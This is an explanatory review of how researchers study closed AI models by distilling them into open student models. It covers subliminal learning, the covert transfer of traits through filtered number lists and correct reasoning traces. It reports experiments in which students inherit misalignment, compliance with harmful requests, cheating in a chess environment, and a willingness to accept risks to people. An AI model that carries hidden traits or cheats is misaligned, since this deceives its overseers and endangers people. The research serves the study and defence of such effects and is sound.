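# Studying closed frontier models through open models trained on their outputs

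## What studying a closed model through an open student means

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, determine those probabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. Customers use these models through a chat window or an API, which lets a program send prompts and receive replies. Other developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download one of these open-weight models, examine its internal workings and train it further.

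An outsider who wants to know why a closed model behaves as it does can collect its replies, train an open-weight model to imitate them, and study that model instead. Researchers call the closed model the teacher, the open one the student, and the training distillation. The student is a proxy, studied in the hope that the findings also hold for the teacher. Whether they do depends on how much of the teacher's behaviour the student learns, and on whether that behaviour has the same causes in both models.

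### What an API withholds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that auditors can attack a model harder, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) when they have access to its weights, activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a text, and gradients show how changing each weight would change the output. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers can use a closed model to prove that some behaviour exists, but can use it for evaluations and comparisons "only in principle" and cannot use it for research on internal mechanisms.

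Fine-tuning through the API used to be a partial exception, though customers never received the weights. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a May 7, 2026 notice changing the availability of self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's email, as quoted by a customer in the developer forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, and nobody can after that.

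With an open student, a researcher can read its activations, fine-tune it at will, and rerun the distillation with one change to see what difference it makes. Studying an open model for its own sake is simpler and often good enough. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a near-frontier model. But findings from studying R1 are about R1 itself, whereas researchers study a student to try to learn about a closed model such as GPT or Claude.

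### How training works, and three ways to distil

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and picks up language, general knowledge and some reasoning. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and may follow a question with more questions. Post-training trains the base model to answer, and shapes much of what users would call its character, such as when it refuses and how readily it agrees. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a stage between these two, called mid-training, which teaches the model about a particular domain.

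Post-training relies mainly on two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with example responses and adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own response, called a rollout, a grader scores it, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The score gives little feedback, since a wrong answer to a maths problem lowers it without showing which line was wrong. Either method can change all the weights or use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. LoRA takes less compute, but in Thinking Machines' maths experiments, LoRA students trailed fully trained ones by 13% after large-scale SFT.

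Distillation on text is SFT with the teacher as the source of the examples. The researcher sends a prompt $x$, stores the reply $y$, and trains the student $q$ to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the reply's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The more a token surprised the student, the harder the training pulls towards it.

Distillation on token probabilities gives the student more information about the teacher than text does. At each position, the student has to match the teacher's whole distribution over possible tokens, while text shows only the token that was sampled. Suppose a teacher begins a reply with "Sorry". The text shows a refusal, but the distribution might show that "Sorry" had a probability of 55% and "Sure" 40%, so another sample could have begun with "Sure". Thinking Machines note that training on sampled text aims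 at the same target on average. With enough samples, text would reveal the same probabilities, but this takes more data.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher only scores it. For each token the student chose, the training penalty is the log of the student's probability for that token minus the log of the teacher's, so the penalty is largest for tokens the teacher would almost never have produced. This method is used because a student trained on the teacher's text has practised only in contexts the teacher produced. One early mistake of its own puts the student in an unfamiliar context, and its errors compound. Thinking Machines compare training on the teacher's text to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of one's own moves.

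An API reliably permits only distillation on text. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, describes text-only access as the practical reality with GPT-5 or Claude, and SFT on that text as the dominant approach. Access to token probabilities varies by model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, developers who surveyed the API got up to five alternatives per token from GPT-5.1 and server errors from GPT-5.2 when they asked for two or more, while the original GPT-5 models refused such requests altogether. These are user reports from one point in time, and one tester later got twenty alternatives from GPT-5.4. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for a token it didn't generate itself, which is even harder to get. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has offered this since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both from the early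 2020s.

Two methods get around this limit by scoring the student's own replies. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to tell the student's replies from those of GPT-5-Chat, and rewarded the student for replies that the network scored as similar to the teacher's. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-chat compare its own answers with the student's, write a checklist of what a good answer needs, and grade the student against it. Their student, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, improved from 24% to 65% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

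The checklist limits how much of the teacher's character can pass to the student. The student never trains on the teacher's own sentences, so a habit that no criterion mentions has no obvious way to reach it. Chi and colleagues found that their plain SFT student shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than their adversarially trained student did, even though the SFT student scored lower on quality. But this overlap in phrasing is weak evidence that a student also picks up a tendency such as flattery.

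### Dispositions and capabilities

The methods papers mostly measure capability, or what a model can do. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a typical result. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, solved 0.76% of the grade-school problems in the GSM8K test before training and 54.78% after SFT on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini. Solutions from Claude and Gemini worked about as well. Training on only questions and final answers raised the score to just 3.43%, so the worked solutions clearly helped. They helped much less on the harder MATH set, where training on questions and final answers gave 11% and training on the three teachers' solutions gave between 12% and 16%.

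*Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) defines a disposition as a stable tendency in a model's behavior that shows up across diverse tasks, independent of accuracy on any of them. For example, if a user insists that 17 times 6 is 112 and asks for confirmation, a model with the capability to calculate the correct answer, 102, may still agree with the user. Its tendency to agree with users or correct them in such cases is a disposition.

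A jump in a student's maths scores is therefore very weak evidence of whether it also picked up the teacher's readiness to agree. Either can transfer without the other. Thinking Machines cite earlier work in which students took on a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* tried to instil tendencies such as calibrated hedging and self-checking, and reports a negative result in its subtitle.

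### Four kinds of student

Students differ a good deal in what anyone knows about their upbringing, and that decides how much they can tell about a teacher.

The best-documented students are those that researchers train specifically to study the teacher. Chi and colleagues trained five open models from the Qwen and Llama families on GPT-5-Chat's replies to 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chats. Their aim was performance, but researchers studying dispositions could use the same method, and would know the starting model, the data and the teacher. They could also train a second copy of the starting model on replies from another source, for comparison.

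An open model from the same developer as the closed model is a different kind of evidence. For example, OpenAI, whose main models are closed, released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. A developer can train such a model without the limits of the API. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that authorised distillation can train a student on the teacher's inner activations. The two models may also share data, graders and training recipes. These connections make a resemblance more likely but its source harder to trace, because an outsider cannot tell whether a shared trait came from the closed model's outputs or from something else in the training.

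Hobbyists also fine-tune open models on GPT or Claude replies, often from datasets that other people collected, and post the weights. Researchers can use these models for free, but the descriptions may leave out which version of the teacher wrote the replies or what other data was used in training. Professional developers also commonly train on outputs from more than one model. *The distillation panic*, an Interconnects essay by a developer of the open Olmo models, says that the Olmo models were distilled from a mix of open and closed models.

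The last group consists of releases that are only alleged to be distilled. The same essay recounts Anthropic's distillation accusation against three Chinese laboratories. It also reports that when counsel asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered, "Partly." Even an admission like that doesn't establish which model was involved, how much data was used or at what stage. In an example from Interconnects, a GPT model produces data to train a small PDF-to-text converter, the converter produces a large corpus, and a new model trains on that corpus. It is unclear whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT.

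Statistical tests for distillation exist, but they suit the teacher's owner better than an outsider. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026), the owner gives the auditor a set of questions, which assumes the owner can identify the suspected distiller's queries in its API logs. Outside researchers don't have these logs.

### The inference, step by step

Using any of these students as a proxy commits the researcher to an argument of this form:

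1. The teacher has trait T.
2. The student has T as well, and acquired it from the teacher.
3. T works alike in both models.
4. So a finding about T in the student holds for the teacher.

Each of the three premises can fail.

Anyone can query the teacher through its API, but a trait observed that way may come from another component of the product the API serves. Michaelov and colleagues list hidden system prompts (instructions that the provider places before the user's text), filters and web search among the parts an outsider cannot separate from the model. If a filter produces some of the refusals, a student trained on those refusals will acquire in its weights a trait that the teacher's weights never had.

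The teacher can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows the label "chat-latest" moving to a new snapshot on June 24, 2026 and again on August 6, so replies collected over that summer would have come from at least two teachers. A provider can also shut a teacher down, after which researchers may no longer be able to check the student against it. OpenAI set August 10, 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-5.2-chat model that Hong and colleagues had used.

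The second premise is partly about where a trait came from, which is easy to forget. The students of Chi and colleagues started as finished assistants, so they already had whatever refusals and manners their developers had trained into them. A trait found after distillation may have been there before, or fine-tuning on almost any assistant's replies may have produced it. To check for these possibilities, researchers can train a control student, which is the same starting model trained in the same way on responses from another source. Suppose the teacher flatters on 60% of test prompts, the student on 50% and the control on 20%. The student's excess over the control, 30 points, divided by the teacher's excess, 40 points, gives a transfer share of 0.75. A share of 0 would mean that none of the trait was passed on, and 1 that all of it was. Reading the training data can't replace this comparison,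 because training on text can sometimes pass on a trait that the text never mentions.

The premise that the trait works the same way in both models is the hardest to defend, and for many purposes it is the one that matters. The teacher may have become agreeable through reinforcement learning on human ratings, in a much larger network, whereas the student became agreeable by imitating the teacher's text. The two could flatter equally often through quite different mechanisms, so a researcher who finds the activations that drive flattery in the student, or an easy way to train it out, has direct evidence only about the student. Querying the teacher cannot confirm a claim about its activations, but it can test some other findings. If a type of prompt reliably sets off the trait in the student, the researcher can send such prompts to the teacher and see whether they do the same there. *From Transparency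 to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit.

Doubts about the three premises also compound, so someone who gives each one an 80% probability, conditional on the ones before it, should give only about 51% to all three being true.

### A precedent from risk scoring

The idea predates chatbots. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used it to audit proprietary risk scores such as COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They could not query the scoring models and had only records of people, their scores and what happened to them afterwards. They trained a transparent student on these records to reproduce the scores. Its predictions are sums of separate contributions from each feature or pair of features, so a reader can plot how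 much age or prior arrests add to the risk. They trained a second model of the same class on the actual outcomes, without the scores, and looked for features whose contributions differed between the two models.

The method was first tested on two scores where its results could be checked. For a published weapon-possession score that gives three features weights of 3, 1 and 1, the student recovered the weights exactly and gave every other feature zero. For a Chicago police score, the student was given sixteen features, including the eight that the police said the score used, and it assigned no importance to the other eight.

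The results for COMPAS were worse. No type of student had a typical error below about 2 points on the ten-point scale, and 3,000 additional records barely helped. Tan and colleagues tested whether the hidden model used a predictive feature that the auditor lacked. If it did, the student's errors and the outcome model's errors should rise and fall together. The two were weakly correlated for COMPAS (0.10 to 0.13), which suggests that the public data left out something the score relied on.

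The parallel with language models is loose. A risk score is one number computed from a short list of features, and the 2017 student was designed to be readable. A distilled language model can be inspected, but it is no easier to understand than any other network of its size. Tan and colleagues also claimed less, since they wanted to know how the inputs related to the scores and did not need the student to compute them the way COMPAS did.

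## How text can carry a trait it never mentions

In the preprint *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained students on lists of numbers generated by their teachers and found that the students picked up the teachers' favourite animals. Subliminal learning would help anyone who studies a closed model through a student, because the student could inherit dispositions that its training text never shows. But the effect depends heavily on the teacher and student having the same starting weights, and outsiders don't have the starting weights of GPT or Claude.

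### The number experiments

In the main experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, with a system prompt telling it that it loved owls. Cloud and colleagues gave it short lists of numbers to continue and discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. This removed 23% to 38% of the replies (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*). They then trained the student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano without the owl prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked about its favourite animal in many different phrasings, the student named owls substantially more often than the original model did. A control student trained on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt showed no such shift, so training on numbers alone does not explain the result. Tests with other animals and several trees gave similar results.

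In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when both training and testing used its default system prompt, and up to 97.9% when both used a system prompt that called it ChatGPT.

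Cloud and colleagues also tested a misaligned teacher, which gave malicious or dangerous answers to ordinary questions after being trained on insecure code. Students trained on its number sequences became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened when students were trained on the teacher's reasoning traces for maths problems, although the researchers kept only traces that were correct and looked harmless. Students trained in the same way on the outputs of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned.

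In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the objection that the filters had missed something. Cloud answered that even the model that wrote the numbers could not match them to traits better than chance. Tests with different student models give stronger evidence against the objection. If the numbers carried an overlooked meaning, any competent model should be able to learn from it. But numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no reliable effect on a Qwen2.5 student, and transfer between different GPT models mostly failed too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, which Cloud and colleagues think is because both started from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights).

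### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explain this pattern with a theorem about one small training step.

A model with weights $w$ produces outputs $f(w)$ on the training prompts. The Jacobian matrix $J$ gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight at the starting weights $w_0$. The teacher takes a small step $d$ on a loss of its own, such as one that rewards naming owls, moving its weights to $w_0+d$. Its outputs on the training prompts therefore change by approximately $Jd$.

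The student also starts at $w_0$, and training reduces the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's, $\tfrac12\lVert f(w)-f(w_0+d)\rVert^2$. At $w_0$ the gradient of this gap is $-J^\top Jd$, so a training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student by

$$s=\eta J^\top J d.$$

The inner product of the two steps shows whether they point in broadly the same direction:

$$d\cdot s=\eta\, d^\top J^\top J d=\eta\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

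A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training prompts are about. Because $d$ was a step downhill on the teacher's own loss, the student's step cannot increase that loss, to a first approximation. If the teacher learned to name owls, imitating the numbers it generates makes the student at least as likely to name them as before. The loss used for language models puts an extra matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$, but this cannot make the product negative.

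A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. Its enthusiasm for owls is $a$, and its output on a number prompt is $ab$. Teacher and student both start at $(1, 2)$, where the number output is 2 and $J=(2,1)$. Training on owls moves the teacher by $d=(0.1, 0)$, which raises its number output to 2.2. The student is then trained only on the number output, where it is 0.2 too low. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves by $0.1\times0.2\times(2,1)=(0.04, 0.02)$, so its enthusiasm for owls rises from 1 to 1.04, although nothing in its training concerned owls. The inner product of the teacher's and student's moves is $0.1\times0.04=0.004$, which is positive, as the theorem requires. If training continued until the number outputs matched exactly, the student's enthusiasm would settle near 1.08, short of the teacher's 1.1, because the increase in $b$ would close part of the gap in the number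 output.

If the student starts at $(-1,-2)$ instead, its number output is again 2, so the two starting models are indistinguishable on number prompts. But its Jacobian is $(-2,-1)$, so the same training moves it by $(-0.04,-0.02)$. This closes the gap in the numbers exactly as well as before, but lowers the student's enthusiasm for owls from $-1$ to $-1.04$.

In general, if the student's Jacobian is $K$ and its initial outputs differ from the teacher's by $c$, the inner product becomes $\eta\,(Kd)\cdot(Jd+c)$, which can be positive or negative. If the two networks have different architectures, as a closed teacher and an open student almost certainly do, $d$ is not a possible change to the student's weights.

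Even for identical starting weights, the theorem guarantees only the direction in which the student moves, not how far, so the transfer could be too small to notice. It assumes that the student trains on the teacher's full, unfiltered output probabilities, while the experiments used sampled, filtered text. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the owl teacher had only a system prompt. Cloud and colleagues did get similar results from fine-tuned teachers and from a small image classifier. In the classifier experiment, a student learned to recognise handwritten digits without training on any digit images or on the outputs that name the digits.

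*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) helps explain why prompting the teacher also works. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues measured the average shift that a trait prompt caused in the teacher's activations. This shift is a steering vector, which researchers can add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. An unprompted teacher with the vector added produced numbers that transmitted the trait, and removing the vector from a prompted teacher stopped nearly all of the transfer. Training also shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed over half of the trait behaviour. So the prompt acts much like a small, fixed change inside the network, which is closer to what the theorem assumes.

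This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Of the sixteen animals that Blank and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5, four had vectors that never made the model favour them, and students didn't acquire a preference for any of those four. The account could also explain why traits fail to transfer between different models. A vector for owls has owl-related effects, which filters remove, and side effects on things like numbers, which are specific to one network. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own vectors to OLMo, another open model, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the corresponding prompts.

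### Divergence tokens

Most of the tokens in a teacher's number lists would be the same whatever animal it favoured. Schrodi and colleagues looked for the exceptions, which they call divergence tokens, where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. For example, after "412, 533," an owl-loving teacher might continue with 654 and a cat-loving one with 671. The student gets some evidence from that position about which teacher it is imitating, but none from a position where both would write a comma.

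To find these tokens, researchers need teachers to compare. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) used a set of alternative teachers, each fine-tuned to prefer one of five animals. Researchers can then mask chosen tokens, so the student still reads them as context but is not trained to predict them. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), masking the divergence tokens mostly removed the transfer in Schrodi and colleagues' experiments. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) notes that training on the divergence tokens alone preserved it. That paper also measured how much each token favoured a trait prompt over a neutral one. In an average training sequence, the top five tokens accounted for 67% of the total for owl preference and 71% for malicious responses.

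In ordinary prose, divergence tokens need not have any obvious connection to the trait. *Imprinting* (2026) compared a teacher that accepted harm with one that avoided it and found that they diverged at about 2% of positions. For the harm-avoiding teacher, these positions were concentrated on function words, such as articles and prepositions, so a search for safety vocabulary would have missed them.

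Zur and colleagues had proposed earlier that particular numbers are entangled with particular animals, so that making "owl" more probable also makes "087" more probable, and vice versa. But Schrodi and colleagues found that traits still transferred when they excluded the entangled tokens. Divergence tokens therefore seem to describe better where the signal is, but they don't explain why learning a few unusual numbers should change a model's favourite animal. Explaining that still requires something like the theorem or the steering vector.

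### The dispute about LoRA

Nief and colleagues argued that the whole effect comes from LoRA, a training shortcut. LoRA's rank setting limits how many independent directions the update to each weight matrix can have. In their experiments, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and both transferred more weakly at lower and higher ranks. The transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in any of three models, and none with plain gradient descent, which doesn't use a separate step size for each weight as popular optimisers such as Adam do.

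Nief and colleagues' result is incomplete because they used the same learning rate at every rank, and low ranks need a higher one. If it were complete, subliminal learning would matter much less, since developers can train all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the rise and fall in transfer, then tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. Transfer was now strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. On 25,800 examples from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

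The fully trained student needed more data, but with 500,000 examples it also acquired the preference strongly. Plain gradient descent also worked when there were enough different examples. A student trained on 100,000 different examples picked up the trait, but one trained for the same number of steps on 10,000 repeated examples did not. Morgulis and Hewitt's *Subliminal Steering* (2026) had already found transfer without LoRA or an adaptive optimiser, using teachers with a steering vector instead of a prompt. Feng and colleagues suggest that low ranks, penalties on large weight changes and additional examples all make it harder for the student to memorise individual lists, so a small general shift towards the teacher becomes the simpler way to fit the data.

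Calling the effect an artifact therefore seems too strong, though Nief and colleagues were right that it depends heavily on training choices. Feng and colleagues report, for each setting, the result at the learning rate where the student expressed the trait most strongly. That is a fair way to show what can transfer, but the trait would probably be weaker in an ordinary training run, where the learning rate is chosen for other reasons.

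Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depended on the system prompt. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with its default system prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. When they switched off the LoRA parameters at just the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect went away. Feng and colleagues' results don't bear on this, because they kept the default prompt in both training and testing. Anyone testing a student for an inherited trait should include the system prompt it had in training, or they may wrongly conclude that nothing transferred.

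### How much passes between identical models

Most of these experiments test whether a trait transfers at all. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's compliance with harmful requests transferred to its student. They varied the compliance of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teachers by applying a refusal-suppressing steering vector at several strengths. Each teacher answered harmless prompts drawn from a pool of 1,000, and they trained a fresh copy of the same model on the answers. GPT-4.1 then judged how many of 100 harmful requests each model fulfilled.

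| Steering strength | None (control) | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 teacher | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama-2 student | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama-2 transfer ratio | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 transfer ratio | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

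The ratio differs from the transfer share only in its denominator, which compares the steered teacher with the unsteered teacher instead of the control student. Qwen students inherited more as their teachers got worse, but Llama students inherited almost nothing until the teacher was complying with nearly every request. A null result with a mildly affected teacher is therefore poor evidence that a stronger version of the trait would not transfer.

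It is less clear that this transfer was subliminal. Konig and colleagues filtered out garbled answers but did not remove text that showed the trait, so a teacher with suppressed refusal might have sounded noticeably more compliant even when answering harmless questions. They also did not train students on the outputs of teachers steered in a random direction, which would show how much of the damage comes from steering itself.

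Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, did include that control when they tested more complicated traits. They steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment, and it tried to cheat in every game. They then trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers.

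Abilities can transfer in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in a phrase, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions reached 44.1% accuracy, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions scored 26.6%. That is a transfer share of about 0.25. Limiting LoRA to the attention layers in both teacher and student raised the student's accuracy to 59.8%.

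In the hardest test, which matters most for anyone with only API access, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network and explained 92% of the variation in them. A student given the teacher's probabilities for its top 32 tokens at each position explained 38%. A student given only the sampled text learned the answer format but explained none of the variation. So even with identical starting weights, text alone may not be enough to pass on a complicated trait.

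Traits also fade when students become teachers in turn. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy on the numbers each one generated, and repeated this for ten generations. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to the test questions, their first students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first students, each generation's rate was on average about a tenth lower than the previous one's. These rates may overstate the effect, since Vo and colleagues chose two of their three starting teachers because an unusually large share of those teachers' output passed the filter.

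Vo and colleagues also found that, with an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the direction typical of owl-loving teachers. When the researchers added one such student's shift to the untrained model, it began to mention owls even with the empty prompt. This is a good argument for having a student's weights, because tests of behaviour alone would have missed the trait.

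The student may also acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers that preferred particular colours, animals, cities and other things. They measured how the probability of each of 30 possible answers changed. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one, and in 508 of those, an answer from the same group, such as a similar colour, did so. If a student is unusually deferential, for example, its teacher may have had a related trait instead.

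### Three routes, and what they predict for a different base

Subliminal learning is one way a student model can come to resemble its teacher. The most familiar way is imitation, where the trait is visible in the training text. For example, if the teacher opens its replies with compliments, a student trained on those replies becomes more likely to do the same.

A student can also pick up a trait by association. During pre-training, a model learns which styles, opinions and kinds of people tend to go together, and fine-tuning on one of these can bring out the others. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on bird names from a past century sometimes took on the persona of someone from that time. The persona didn't have to come from a teacher, because the models had already learned who used such names. Similarly, a teacher's brisk, formal style might make a student more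 likely to contradict users, even if no reply in the training data contradicts anyone.

Association can be hard to tell from subliminal learning. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher that is fond of, for example, the United Kingdom answers ordinary questions, and filters remove every answer that seems to hint at this preference. Students trained on the remaining answers can pick up the preference even if their base model differs from the teacher's, unlike in the number experiments. Feng and colleagues recount that later investigators found faint traces of the preference in those answers, which human readers and language models could often spot. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) also treats phantom transfer as an effect of meaning, in contrast to subliminal learning.

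The three routes should have different effects on an open student of a closed teacher. Suppose researchers train a Qwen model on replies from a GPT model that often flatters its users. If the trait passes by imitation, the student will flatter about as much as the collected replies do, and deleting the flattering replies will largely prevent it. If the trait passes by association, some flattery may survive the deletion, because the remaining replies still have the warm, eager tone of people who flatter. How much survives should depend on whether Qwen's pre-training linked that tone with flattery. If the trait passes by subliminal learning, almost no flattery should transfer once the flattering replies are gone, because the two models have different starting weights.

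Feng and colleagues saw weak subliminal transfer between different base models, and report that Schrodi and colleagues did too. Vo and colleagues describe the condition for transfer in the *Nature* version as sharing a base or being "behaviorally matched", so transfer may also be possible between models that are only very similar. The best candidate would be an open model built from the same checkpoint as its developer's closed model, just as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were probably built from the same checkpoint. An outsider would need to know that the two models shared a checkpoint, and developers rarely publish that.

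Researchers who train a student model on a closed model's outputs should therefore usually expect it to acquire traits through imitation or association. Such a student is poorly suited to discovering dispositions that don't show in the teacher's replies. To study a trait, researchers need to collect enough replies to prompts that bring it out. They also need to check whether the teacher has the trait, because association can give a student traits that its teacher never had.

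## Planted traits that cross model families

A closed teacher and an open student almost never start from the same weights, so outsiders can learn more from experiments that pair models from different families than from the owl experiments. Several groups have run such experiments by planting a trait in the teacher. They knew what the student should inherit, and could compare the teacher with a copy that lacked only that trait. These comparisons are cleaner than any an outsider can make with a closed model's own traits, since nobody outside Anthropic, for example, can get a copy of Claude with one disposition removed.

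### Correct science answers from a reckless teacher

Tang and Yen's *Imprinting* is the most thorough of these experiments. Tang and Yen wanted teachers that differed in little besides how much risk to people they would accept. The training material was 22 unfinished first-person sentences, each with two possible endings. One begins "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". In the harm-avoiding ending, the speaker delays the change until the risk is gone, and in the harm-accepting one, the speaker treats two percent as low enough to proceed.

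They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B towards the harm-accepting endings and another towards the harm-avoiding ones. During training, they pushed each copy's activations towards the wrong ending, so that it had to learn the right one robustly. They did the same with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. As a control, they trained a third copy of each model on 22 sentences about neutral matters such as units and list order. The control was needed because, in a pilot with agree-or-disagree statements, the format alone had reproduced 68% of the shift towards accepting harm.

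The trait was measured with ManagerBench, a test in which a model running an operation must choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting copy in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding copy in 56.3%. Scores for knowledge, instruction following and compliance with harmful requests didn't change significantly.

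The teachers then wrote step-by-step solutions to 16,364 science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept a question only if all four versions of the teacher had answered it correctly at least once. For the Qwen teachers, this left 6,943 questions, and none of the solutions contained a harmful request or a refusal. Each student trained on one teacher's correct solutions. The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Ministral-8B (from Mistral) and Granite-4.1-8B (from IBM). The table gives the percentage of ManagerBench scenarios in which each model avoided harm. The last column is the difference between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting columns.

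| Model | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B teachers** | – | 50.6 | 24.9 | 56.3 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Ministral-8B student | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| **Mistral-Small teachers** | – | 36.8 | 21.2 | 48.0 | 26.8 |
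| Qwen2.5-7B student | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 13.5 |
| Ministral-8B student | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

All three students of the Qwen teachers ended up in the same order as their teachers. The largest gaps, 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 for Granite, somewhat overstate the effect because each comes from a single training run. Two repeats with different random seeds gave 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The averages over all three runs are about 23 and 20 points, or roughly 60% to 75% of the gap between the teachers. That is still a large effect for correct answers to science questions to have, and the difference was statistically significant in every run.

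Interpreting these results requires a comparison with the students of the original teacher. Granite avoided harm in 24.1% of scenarios before training, 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, and 44.7% after learning from the original Qwen3-32B. A researcher who compared only the first two figures would have seen Granite become slightly more careful and missed the planted trait.

Granite also seems to have learned some general caution from the harm-avoiding teacher. In scenarios where only property was at risk, the right choice was to press on with the goal. Granite did so 94.7% of the time before training and 81.7% afterward.

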